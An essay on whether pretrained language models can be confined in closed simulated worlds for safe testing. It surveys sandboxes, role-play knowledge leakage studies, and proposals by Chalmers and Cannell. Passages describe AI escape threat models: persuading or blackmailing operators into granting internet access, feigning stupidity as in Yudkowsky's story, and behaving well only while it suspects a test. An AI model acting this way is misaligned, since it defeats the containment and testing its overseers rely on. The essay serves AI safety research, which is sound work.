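# Why pretrained language models cannot be placed in a closed simulated world

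## Closed simulations, sandboxes and pretrained models

A closed simulated world is a computer simulation designed so that its inhabitant can neither affect nor know about anything outside it. Some writers on AI safety have proposed raising and testing powerful AI systems in such worlds, reasoning that an AI that knows of no other place has nowhere to escape to. How well this can work depends on where the AI got its knowledge.

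Suppose two villagers live in a simulated fantasy village. One is an agent that began as a blank learning program and has spent its whole existence there, so it formed all its concepts from what it has seen in the village, including wells, goats, neighbours and some magic. It has never met the word "computer". The other is a part played by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learned from an enormous collection of internet text before anyone gave it the part. This villager can talk about goats too, but the model's training text also covered operating systems, stock markets and AI laboratories.

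*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each played by ChatGPT from a one-paragraph description and a running record of what the character had seen and done. A resident named Yuriko described a neighbour who happened to be named Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". Park and colleagues trace the remark to the language model's world knowledge, and nothing that had happened in Smallville could account for it.

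### Limiting actions and limiting beliefs

A sandbox, a standard way to confine an untrusted program, is a virtual machine, container or similar barrier that limits what the program can do. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, collects several official definitions. All of them concern permissions and access to things like files and the network, and none mentions the information a program contains.

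*Beyond permission prompts* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a working sandbox for its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working directory, and its internet traffic must go through a separate program that checks each destination. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and on any program it starts.

This is why a sandbox can hold a program that has full information about the sandbox. When the program tries to change a forbidden file, the operating system checks the program's permissions and refuses. The result is the same whether or not the program has detected the sandbox, and whatever the purpose of the change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of passwords and keys, which nothing inside the sandbox can leak if they never enter it, whether the attempt begins with a user, an attacker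 or the model.

An agent in a sandbox can still learn about the world outside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took some initial measures to stop it learning about its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, from inside the sandbox, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of its human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

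A closed simulated world is supposed to limit beliefs as well as actions. The sandbox protects files, networks and machines against a program that tries to reach them. The closed world is meant to go further back, so that the agent never forms a plan about the outside and never adjusts its conduct to an audience it suspects. The two can go together, and sensible experimenters would run their simulated village inside a sandbox anyway. For the world to count as closed, three conditions have to hold at once:

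- Nothing gets out. No action inside the simulation affects anything outside it.
- Nothing gets in. While the simulation runs, no information about the outside reaches the agent.
- The agent brings nothing with it. When it enters the simulation, it has no knowledge of the outside.

A closed simulation cannot completely ban information from getting out, because a simulation nobody can observe is useless. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell calls a closed test world a "simbox" and suggests that almost nothing except a score should leave it when an agent offers little benefit for its risk. Keeping outside information from getting in takes continuous care, and AISI's experience shows how stray clues defeat that effort. Operators who find such clues can at least remove them and start again.

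Training determines what an agent knows before the simulation begins, and even the best-run simulation cannot make the agent unlearn it. This causes trouble for language models because of how developers make them.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

*How models are made*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, divides the process into pretraining, post-training and inference (ordinary use). Only pretraining and post-training change the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

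In pretraining the model learns to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks at the token that really came next and computes an error, usually called the loss:

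loss = −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

A model that gives every token in GPT-3's vocabulary the same probability gives the right token a probability of 1 in 50,257, for a loss of about 10.8. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

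Grammar suggests that the last word of "The Wealth of Nations was written by Adam Smith" is a surname, but that leaves thousands of candidates, and the preceding words don't specify which one. To put most of its probability on "Smith", a model needs the fact or something equivalent. This ends up in the weights, although nobody entered it there directly, because the weights are all the model carries over from one document to the next. Likewise, predicting a web server manual well takes some knowledge of servers, and predicting an article about how AI companies test their products well takes some knowledge of those tests.

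*Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the pretraining text. In *LMEnt* (2025), researchers tested a model with a billion weights after every 20,000 steps of pretraining. It recalled frequent facts better than rare ones, and it forgot some facts while learning others. A model may therefore retain little from one obscure web page. But computers, the internet and human beings appear so often that it is hard to imagine a large sample of the web that failed to teach a model about them.

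The samples are very large. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and data collected by Anthropic's own crawler, including technical documentation and open-source software. Some of the data dates from July 2026, the month of the model's release. Anthropic says it may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models, in which case part of the text comes from inside an AI laboratory.

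Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. People write examples of good answers and rank the model's own attempts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. All of this adjusts weights that already encode what the model learned in pretraining. Training a web-trained model in a simulated village for years would also adjust those weights, and experimenters would have no particular reason to expect what it learned from the web to disappear.

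Anthropic's *The persona selection model* distinguishes an AI system from the characters it can play. It compares such a character to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss without supposing that he exists. On this account, pretraining supplies many characters, and post-training mostly refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Anthropic says it is unsure how complete the account is, but the distinction is sound enough to apply to the village, where the villager is ignorant of computers as a character even though the system playing the villager knows about them.

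### Weights and context

A developer who wants a model to play a villager will typically write a prompt saying that it is a miller in a kingdom without electricity. That prompt is context, the text or other input that a model gets while it runs. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) treats weights and context as two separate carriers of memory. The model stores what it picks up from context in temporary internal states that it computes as it reads, and its weights do not change. The prompt therefore does not alter what the weights hold about electricity. The model may not even follow the prompt when the two conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in pretraining.

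In recent role-play experiments, language models used facts that their characters could not have known. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built scenes in which the model's input contained such a fact, for instance an object's hiding place, mentioned in a language the character did not speak. Each scene was paired with another containing a different hidden fact, to measure how often characters would guess correctly by chance. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used the hidden fact 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when they could not understand the speech, and 72 points more often when they could not hear it. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying." The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe.

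Nobody can do that with the weights at the moment of use, because there is no passage to delete. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case by having six models play 40 real and fictional characters and asking about things from outside the character's era or fictional universe, so that the right response was to decline. When asked only whether the character knew of the thing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly said no 86.9% of the time, but when asked for a concrete fact about it, the model declined only 45.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with 94.0% and 64.4%. These were multiple-choice questions that listed possible answers alongside the option to decline, which may make a model more likely to answer than it would be in conversation, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to a simulated village. The facts do appear to have come from the weights.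 Han and colleagues found 519 cases in which GPT-5.5 correctly said the character would not know of something but then gave the correct fact about it anyway, and in 510 of them it also answered correctly when it played the person or character in question.

Better role-play would not remove a pretrained model's knowledge of the outside world. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's study rarely revealed the hidden fact, yet all six could translate the foreign words in at least 92% of scenes when Zhang asked them to. The five had omitted information they could interpret. Similarly, a web-trained model playing a villager would still contain information about computers even if it never mentioned one.

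The villager who grew up in the village corresponds to a from-scratch agent, whose weights start as random numbers and which learns only from its simulated environment. Cannell describes agents of this kind, which are born in the simulation and lack even the words for computation and simulation. He compares them to an Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE, who might with luck become a Pythagoras or a Plato but would more likely become a farmer. This is a thought experiment and isn't based on any trained agent. Still, the claim that such an agent starts with no knowledge of our world needs little support, since random numbers contain no facts about California. It is much less clear whether the agent could infer from its surroundings that an outside world exists, or whether it would ever become capable enough to be worth testing.

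### Escape and honest testing

A closed simulation might serve to stop an AI from escaping or to get reliable results from a test. Cannell wants both. He grants that an AI which had digested much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation could be hard to contain, but he worries more that this awareness would spoil the test. If experimenters want to learn whether an agent with great power over its neighbours would help them or rob them, they need an agent that does not think anyone is judging its conduct. An agent that expects a reward for good conduct has a reason to help its neighbours whatever its real inclinations are.

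The two purposes differ in how much they depend on the agent's ignorance. An agent needs some way to act on the outside world to escape, and a sandbox can block this however much the agent knows. Knowledge does make containment harder, because an agent that understands operating systems can look for flaws in the one that confines it, and an agent that understands people can try to persuade its operators to help it. But the agent stays confined as long as the barrier holds and the operators don't act on its behalf.

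Testing is easier to ruin than containment, because an agent in a perfect sandbox can still recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well until the test ends. Even a moderate suspicion could make good behaviour the safer choice. In another respect, honest testing requires less than containment does. An agent that knew all about computers but believed its surroundings were the real world would still show the experimenters how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The same agent would remain an escape risk, because a single convincing clue could change its mind about where it is, and it would already know a good deal about the world outside.

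## The case for raising an AI inside a closed simulation

If an AI raised in a closed simulation turned out cruel or power-hungry, it would hurt nobody outside, and its developers could change the design and start again. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a 2023 post by a supporter of the idea, describes the benefit as unlimited retries at alignment, which means getting an AI to want what people want. For this to work, the AI must learn nothing about the real world and must believe that nobody there is watching it.

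### Why information must not leak in

The philosopher David Chalmers called the idea the "leakproof singularity" in a 2009 talk. He used "singularity" to mean a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of AI designs a smarter one. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he was betting on simulated evolution to produce such systems, so they would be created in the virtual world as well as tested there.

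Chalmers explained his reasoning in an article the following year. Developers who program an AI directly can try to write good values into it. If the AI instead emerges from learning or evolution, they control only the starting point and the process, so they will want to check the result before releasing it into our world. Checking it in a robot body would be dangerous, because it could injure people and would compete with them for space and energy. In a virtual world, it could act freely without directly affecting ours, and people could observe it in many different settings.

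The operators of a closed simulation can connect the AI to the internet or build it a body, so an AI that knows about them can try to persuade them to do so. It could offer to cure diseases or end poverty. Chalmers expected a system far more intelligent than humans to work out from human psychology which messages would get it released, and it would learn that psychology from human texts even without any conversation. The operators therefore have to keep the AI from learning about them by not talking to it and by removing, as far as they can, every quirk of the simulated world that hints at a designer.

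Chalmers did not think a closed simulation would hold a superintelligence, by which he meant a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. Such a system would probably notice hints that its makers had overlooked. Even if it noticed none, it could consider that somebody might have designed its world and plan an escape. He concluded that a leakproof simulation was impossible, but he still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe an AI without giving it control over anything of theirs, and he thought starting in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

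If the early systems behaved well, their operators could lower the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and physical bodies later. If the systems behaved badly, the operators could keep them isolated and slow the simulation down. Chalmers was reluctant to have it switched off, because he thought killing a population of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentaries on the article, Chalmers adds that simulations nobody observes may pose little danger to the people who run them. He imagines millions of simulated universes running overnight, with someone collecting statistics at the end. Jacob Cannell's rule that a risky agent's simulation should release little more than a score has the same advantage, because an agent can do little to win over people who see only a number. But those people also learn much less about what the agent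 is like.

### What the inhabitants would believe

Chalmers wanted to keep an AI from learning about its makers. Cannell's *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010) goes further and proposes agents with good reason to believe that they have no makers. Most thinking about safe AI at the time assumed a system that knew it was an AI and knew that humans existed. Cannell dropped both assumptions. He would raise a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they believed they were human and all the evidence available to them supported that belief. They would not try to escape because they would have no reason to think they were confined. The operators could pause and rewind the world and listen to the inhabitants' thoughts.

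In this early version, Cannell wanted the inhabitants to do useful research, for instance on faster computers or on uploading, which means copying a human mind into a machine. But such researchers would know what a computer is, and one of them might eventually wonder whether their own world is running on one. Cannell suggested doctoring their science so that brains looked more powerful than they are, computers looked weaker, and AI seemed a long way off. He recognized that the more he doctored the science, the less useful the inhabitants' results would be to us.

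By 2022, Cannell had proposed a different use for the simulated inhabitants. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* places them in low-technology worlds, historical or fantastic, that have no computers and no words for computers. Their senses also develop in these worlds. He argues that an agent that grew up in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four spatial dimensions.

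The agents generally live and die inside the simulation, but they can still be useful because Cannell mainly wants to test designs. Developers would run many agents of different designs, find a design that reliably produces kind and capable individuals, and then train a new agent of that design outside the simulation, so the tested agents would never have to learn that our world exists. Cannell estimates that this would add about one training run.

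An AI design that does well in a low-tech simulated world might still be hopeless at engineering, and developers would want to know. Cannell proposes addressing this with magic, a system of hidden rules that agents have every reason to work out because the rules give them power over their surroundings. World designers can fit the equivalent of centuries of technical progress into this system, including counterparts of nuclear weapons and of uploading (resurrection spells, for example), without showing the inhabitants any electronics.

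The simplest simbox he describes is a text adventure in which a language model narrates the world and the agents type what they want to do. Later versions would resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look real. The text version's weakness is that the narrator was trained on text about our world, even if the agents were not. If it made a slip like the one in Smallville, where a character named Adam Smith was credited with the real economist's book, it would reveal information about our world to the agents.

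### Testing agents that suspect no test

The full-scale test in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* is a story in which one agent grows up, acquires great powers and wins control of its world. It can then either sacrifice its own life to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or keep permanent power for itself to everyone else's detriment. Cannell considers this a fair proxy for the decision a powerful AI might one day make about us.

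Human judges would score the agents' behavior and would be allowed to inspect their minds. The scores never go back into the simulation, so the agents cannot learn to please the judges. At the end, developers could also copy the losers out, show them several finished worlds and ask which one they would choose to live in again. If the losers want to return to a world where they lost, the winner there presumably treated them well.

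Giving up its life for the others is good evidence of the winner's kindness only if the winner expected no reward after death. The judges could search its thoughts for the motive, but Cannell suspects that doing this for every important decision would take too many resources.

An inhabitant who knows nothing about computers could still expect such a reward if they believed in a religion with a judgement after death. Cannell therefore considers religion a bigger design problem than escape. Belief in an afterlife with some kind of judgement arose repeatedly in human history, but he finds Greek philosophy and Confucianism encouraging. If the designers find it hard to prevent such beliefs, they could provide an afterlife that rewards something unrelated to kindness. He mentions the Aztec paradise for people who died from lightning, drowning or particular diseases.

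The 2010 essay considered using religion in the opposite way. One of its worlds has an openly active god called Omega, which works miracles and promises heaven or hell, partly to steer the inhabitants away from dangerous discoveries. Omega might keep a workforce in order, but it would ruin a test of character.

Cannell admits that Plato came vaguely close to the idea of a simulated world without computers. He sees no risk of escape in that, and he is surely right, since merely suspecting that the world is simulated doesn't provide a way out of it. Such a suspicion might still spoil a test, though.

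### Two worlds with one interface

Could an inhabitant settle the matter by experiment? Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, approach a related problem mathematically. They begin with the philosophers' brain in a vat, a brain that receives all its sensations from a computer and may have no way to tell. What matters to any agent, they argue, is the set of actions it can take, the set of outcomes it can observe, and the statistical relation between the two. They call this relation the interface. With a for actions and y for outcomes, and assuming that later actions cannot change earlier outcomes, it is a collection of probabilities:

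interface = { p(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …, aₜ), for every time t }

A smaller version of their example, a robot with a deck of cards, shows how two quite different worlds can share an interface. The deck has one spade, one heart and one diamond. The robot sees only the colour of the top card. It can press "next", which moves the top card to the bottom, or "shuffle", which puts the deck in random order.

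The other world has no cards in it. A computer stores a number from 1 to 3 and shows black when the number is 1 and red otherwise. "Next" lowers the number by one, with 1 going back to 3, and "shuffle" picks a number at random. If the robot shuffles and then presses "next" twice, it can see three sequences:

| Colours seen | Order of the cards | Stored number | Probability in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
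| black, red, red | spade first (2 of 6 orders) | 1 | 1/3 |
| red, black, red | spade second (2 of 6 orders) | 2 | 1/3 |
| red, red, black | spade third (2 of 6 orders) | 3 | 1/3 |

After that, the colours repeat in both worlds until the next shuffle. The card world has six states and the number world has three, because the card world also distinguishes whether the heart or the diamond comes first. A robot that sees only colours cannot learn which comes first from any sequence of button presses.

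Being clever does not help the robot. The probability of any history of actions and outcomes is a product with two factors for each step:

p(history | world) = product over all steps of [ p(action | history so far) × p(outcome | history so far, action) ]

The agent's own way of choosing determines the action factor, and the interface determines the outcome factor. If two worlds have the same interface, every history is exactly as probable in one as in the other, whatever the agent does. Bayes' rule then gives

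p(cards | history) / p(number | history) = p(cards) / p(number)

Even a million experiments would not change the agent's odds that it is in a compressed world rather than a full simulation. Rosas and colleagues can therefore say that, in principle, the agent cannot tell the two apart, however smart or powerful it is.

The compression can be enormous. Their 13-card deck has about 6.2 billion possible orders. They put the smaller model at roughly 169 states, which record how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle. That number is too small once the robot has gone through the whole deck, because the colours then repeat in a fixed order that it could have memorised. A model that also stores the colour order needs at most 16,383 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion.

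Rosas and colleagues write about testing agents before release, not raising them in ignorance. They want test worlds that take few resources to run and match the real environment, so that an agent's behaviour in the test carries over to the real environment. They assume nothing about the agent's training or knowledge, and they leave approximate matches for later work.

Cannell's village does not match our world at all, so the result helps him in a narrower way. No experiment by a villager can distinguish a village that is all there is from an identical one running undisturbed on a computer, because the two share an interface. But the result does not determine what odds a villager should start with. A villager who arrived convinced that most places with wizards in them are computer games could keep that belief for life without contradicting the mathematics.

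### Clues left by the builders

Even if a simulation exactly matches some possible natural world, a curious inhabitant can still find evidence that it is a simulation by comparing simulations in general with natural worlds in general. Suppose that distant mountains lose their detail whenever nobody is close to them. This doesn't prove that the world is simulated, because a natural law could have the same effect. But such shortcuts are common in computer graphics and would be strange in nature, so anyone who knew both facts should become more suspicious.

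A commenter on the 2010 essay pressed this objection. The commenter argued that inhabitants will believe their world has no designer only if it could have grown from very simple beginnings. Nobody has the computing power to simulate a universe from its beginnings to a civilisation, and any shortcuts the builders take will leave traces. Cannell replied that the simulation could start a few generations back, that simple programs could play most of the population, and that inhabitants whose eyes had developed in simulated light would be easy to satisfy. He also asked how the commenter knew that our own world was not a simulation. The commenter replied, "I'm not in a sim written by agents who are dumber than me", but later limited this claim to makers for whom computing is expensive. Computing is expensive for us, so the objection still largely applies to Cannell's proposal.

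Cannell could have added that a flaw is a clue only to someone who knows what flawed programs look like. An example from Chalmers illustrates this, though he doesn't draw this lesson from it. He suggests that the builders might save computing power by simulating a simple physical world and running the inhabitants' minds separately. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then find no brain that did the thinking. Chalmers expects them to become dualists, who hold that mind and matter are separate. A programmer in their position might recognise the design of a video game, but the inhabitants would have a reasonable explanation in dualism and no particular reason to look for a programmer.

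Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already described minds that needed no such background. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker over an Earth whose people are somewhat cleverer than us. After six weeks they have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists have a fairly good theory of the five-dimensional universe the pictures come from. Much later the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the word for "rock". People conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computers. They pretend to be stupid, persuade the creatures to give them internet access, and get one of the creatures to mix the ingredients for microscopic machines. Between the first conversation and the creatures' defeat, the creatures experience three days while half a billion years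 pass on Earth.

Yudkowsky grants that a finite amount of data supports only a finite amount of inference. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But thirty ideally informative bits would be enough to single out one possibility among a billion equally likely ones, and the first picture alone has more than four million bits. He adds that a bit can never provide information about anything it isn't correlated with.

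Cannell knew the story, and when critics of the 2010 essay raised the same kind of worry, he answered that the story's plot depends on the creatures sending messages. Information enters his simulated world once, during construction, and afterwards only flows out. This is a good answer to the second half of the story, because without pictures and language lessons the people of Earth would have had nobody to study or persuade.

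It is a weaker answer to the first half. An entire world enters during construction. That world likely contains far more than four million bits, and much of it correlates with the people who made it. They chose the physics, wrote the religions and worked out the magic, and the inhabitants can study the result for as long as the simulation runs. Cannell's own designs also make exceptions to the rule, each of which brings in something new from outside. The 2010 essay lets operators influence the inhabitants through dreams and by taking over minor characters, and *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* allows human avatars to guide the agents' early training.

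His later defence, in the 2022 essay, relies on computing power. He concedes that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from a single short lifetime of observation, but guesses that this would take about as much computing as the whole of human civilisation, which the operators would almost certainly notice. Even then, he thinks, it could escape a well-designed world only by manipulating people, and it would know very little about them. He compares it to a superintelligence that has seen nothing but the Atari game it plays, and can only guess at humanity by simulating whole multiverses, most of them full of aliens.

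These are rough guesses, and like Chalmers's verdict, they give no reason to think a simulation could hold a superintelligence permanently. But they do make Yudkowsky's story a poor match for the agents Cannell has in mind, which have roughly human ability. The people in the story think roughly sixty billion times faster than their captors. Cannell expects the hardware of early human-level AI to rule out very large speed-ups, and the operators of a simbox control how fast it runs anyway. However, running it slowly makes each simulated lifetime take longer, so the developers get fewer of the retries that made the idea attractive.

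## The case that pretraining rules out a closed simulation

Chalmers and Cannell both assume that an agent in a closed simulation gets its education there. A language model gets most of its education earlier, from text about our world. This difference is the basis of an argument that no such model can live in a closed simulation:

1. Information about the real world can reach an agent by three routes: the design of its simulated world, what it observes while the simulation runs, and what its weights hold at the start.
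2. Careful builders can keep most clues out of the design, and careful operators can keep outside information out of the observations.
3. Pretraining on ordinary human text fills the weights with information about the real world.
4. Running the simulation does not remove that information.
5. A model pretrained on ordinary human text therefore knows about the outside from the start, however good the simulation is.

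The list of routes looks complete. A program's contents at any moment depend on how it started, what inputs it has received since, and any random numbers it has drawn, and random numbers contain no information about the real world. A from-scratch agent also starts with the learning program its developers wrote, which might reveal a little about them but contains far less information than an encyclopaedia.

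Even a perfect interface would not close the simulation. Such an interface gives an agent no evidence about whether its village is real or simulated, so the agent's odds between the two stay where they started. A web-trained model's starting odds can draw on everything in its training data about villages, computers and people who build such simulations.

Chalmers argued in 2010 for keeping information about people away from a simulated AI, partly because of the same worry about text. The developers of a language model cannot follow this advice, because they train the model on human text. Chalmers was also writing about a system that could work out our psychology for itself. A weaker model could learn it from its training text, which includes psychology textbooks and accounts of how confidence tricksters work.

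*We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world not ours*, a 2026 post, describes what pretraining provides as a map. The map shows that the model is an AI in a laboratory, that people train and evaluate it and can switch it off, and what the world outside is like. According to the post, any capable mind could come up with the idea of deceiving people or breaking out without getting it from human text. If that is right, an agent without the map might still want to escape, but it would not know where to start.

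### A dispute about what follows

Cannell accepted most of this argument in 2022, in the comments on *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A "sharp left turn" is the point where an AI's abilities outgrow its alignment and it begins to exploit flaws in what its developers taught it to want. The post argues that this would be most dangerous at around human level, because researchers could safely study the failures if they happened in weaker systems, and if the turn happened only in much stronger systems, researchers could first use those systems to help solve the problem.

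Cannell objected that researchers could study human-level systems safely too, because containing them in well-made simulations was likely to be easy. The author doubted this and expected such systems to look something like large language models. Nobody would select their training text by hand, so it would contain plenty about programming computers and manipulating people. Cannell's agents would know only a primitive world, whereas the author expected systems trained on "giant corpuses of (mostly) post-1000BC text". The author thought containment would most likely fail when a model got someone in the laboratory to connect it to the internet. It might convince them that this would help some project, promise to pay them later, or blackmail them.

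Cannell replied that an agent could hardly do this without knowing what a laboratory or the internet was. He agreed that a model trained on our internet could be very hard to contain, and called this "a key part of my argument." In his view, an AI that is hard to contain is hard to test, and developers who cannot test their designs will probably fail to make them safe. He concluded that nobody should give an untested human-level AI access to humanity's accumulated knowledge.

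The author did not see how anyone could prevent it. Companies had strong commercial reasons to do it, and WebGPT, a language model that could search the web, already existed. Cannell answered that the field's current direction was no reason to continue in it, and that people who learn their train is heading for a collision should change course or jump.

The author and Cannell agreed that a web-trained model would be hard to contain but disagreed on what to do about it. The author was predicting how developers would train their models, while Cannell was saying how they should. The prediction has held up well. Claude Opus 5, for example, was trained on ten trillion tokens. But the prediction's success does not refute Cannell's recommendation.

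He expected a human-level AI to contain a language model as one module among several, much as a brain contains language areas. He thought that training only this module on the internet was not dangerous by itself. But an agent with such a module could presumably use what the module had learned, so an agent for a simbox would need a language module trained on other text.

*Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) also supports simulated worlds, but only for future models that are not trained on human data. It proposes giving those models a subtly false picture of our world. It calls current models extremely worldly, since they have read more about humanity than almost any person could.

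### One village, two agents

Suppose developers simulate a village in thirteenth-century England, where the most complicated machine is a watermill. They put a language model trained on web data and an agent trained from scratch into identical copies of the village and give both the same observations. How language models learn makes it fairly clear what knowledge each could draw on.

Before anything happens, the web-trained model can recall that computers exist, that people use them to run games set in medieval villages, and that AI companies test their models in invented situations. It can probably recall something about Smallville. It is unlikely to know who is running the simulation today or how the laboratory has arranged its network, because those facts may appear nowhere in its training text. The from-scratch agent can recall nothing. Once the simulation starts, they might draw these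 conclusions:

| What both agents observe | What the web-trained model can infer | What the from-scratch agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes in the stew | Potatoes reached Europe in the sixteenth century, so this is not the thirteenth | People here eat potatoes |
| Neighbours who speak modern English | The villagers' speech comes from a much later time | This is how people talk |
| A miller who answers every question about the flood in the same words | Scripted characters in games do this | The miller repeats himself |
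| Experiences that all arrive as written text | Text adventures and chat programs work this way | This is what experience is like |

Such clues could add up quickly for the web-trained model. Suppose it initially thinks a real village is 1,000 times as likely as a simulated one. If potatoes are 50 times as likely to turn up in a simulated medieval village as in a real one, seeing them cuts the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the real village. If modern English is 100 times as likely in a simulation, encountering it too shifts the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of the simulation. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them treats the clues as independent. A clever enough from-scratch agent could do the same multiplication, but it could not estimate how much more likely each clue is in a simulation, because that requires knowing something about both real medieval villages and simulated ones.

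The developers can remove clues by replacing the potatoes with turnips, rewriting the dialogue in Middle English and giving the miller more to say. But the model will still know from pretraining that there were no language models in the Middle Ages. If it also knows that it is a language model, it can conclude that this is not a real medieval village, even if every detail is right. It might never draw that conclusion, though, because it could know the general fact without applying it to itself.

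Even twenty years in the village would be a tiny part of the model's training. In a footnote to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell assumes that a person takes in the equivalent of 300 tokens a minute, day and night. At that rate, twenty years would provide about 3.2 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the ten trillion used in pretraining. Later training can have effects out of proportion to its size, so life in the village might still crowd out some of what the model had read. But anyone who relied on forgetting would have to show that it had happened, and that it had affected the model's knowledge of computers as well as its willingness to mention them.

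### What the argument does and does not rule out

The village is not a closed world for the web-trained model, because pretraining gave the model information about the world outside. This argument depends on pretraining with ordinary human text, so it does not rule out a closed world for every AI. It does not apply to the from-scratch agent in the other copy of the village, or to a model whose training text describes some other world.

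The 2026 post reports a separate argument for the stronger conclusion, which Liron Shapira made on the livestream *Doom Debates*. He objected that nobody can hide reality from a superintelligence because every piece of knowledge connects to others. A brilliant agent taught everything except special relativity would keep meeting the inconsistencies that led physicists to the theory, and would eventually reconstruct it. The post's author replies that this works against removing a few facts from an otherwise accurate picture of our world, but that the gaps in a wholly invented world would not point towards ours. The author concedes, however, that a superintelligence would also see through an invented world unless a monitor stopped it in time.

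If Shapira is right, no closed simulation can keep a superintelligence ignorant, whether or not it was pretrained, because an agent trained from scratch would also work out the truth once it became clever enough. His objection therefore cannot extend the pretraining argument to agents of roughly human ability, which are the ones Cannell wants to test.

The argument does support the narrower claim that nobody can keep a model ignorant of our world by controlling its surroundings if it learned from ordinary human text. A very small model might be an exception because it might learn little about computers, though it would probably be too weak to be worth testing. Developers might also try to remove knowledge from the weights after pretraining, but that would change the model rather than its surroundings.

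Knowing about computers also doesn't tell a model how to get out. During the 2022 exchange, Cannell asked the post's author how the author would escape if our own world were a simulation. Most readers of that forum knew a lot about computers, and presumably none of them had a workable plan. But if we live in a simulation, everything we know about computers concerns machines inside it, and the machine that runs our world might be nothing like them. A web-trained model has learned about the kinds of processor, operating system and laboratory that exist outside its simulation. It may still fail to escape, or never suspect that it is in a simulation, but it would start with relevant knowledge that we would lack.

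### Playing someone who knows nothing

In role-play experiments by Zhang and by Han and colleagues, models often used facts that their characters should not have had. This counts against the idea that developers can simply have a knowledgeable model play an ignorant character. A defender of the idea could hope that better instructions would solve the problem.

Forecasting researchers have tested such instructions because they want to measure how well language models predict events without having to wait years for the outcomes. They ask models to pretend that it is still some earlier year. A typical prompt, from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), gives a cutoff date for the model's memory and instructs the model to assume that it never learned anything later.

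*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with prompts of this kind. On 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They succeeded about 70% of the time on 303 words that were new or had changed meaning, but about 19.2% of the time on 689 questions where a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. In one of these, a model told to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018 was asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The answer in 2018 would have been 2020, so a model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge of the pandemic.

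Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with around 12% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which had no such training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a convincing performance, but it isn't evidence that the models are ignorant of later events, because a model that knows all about the pandemic can still work out what a person in 2018 would have said.

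Pretending is harder when the right answer is a degree of uncertainty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other events came later, so the models could not have seen them. Each forecast received a Brier score, where p is the probability that the model gave to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

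Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the pretence had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both groups of questions, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The share ranged from 33% on politics and geopolitics questions to 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress because the models have learned it more deeply.

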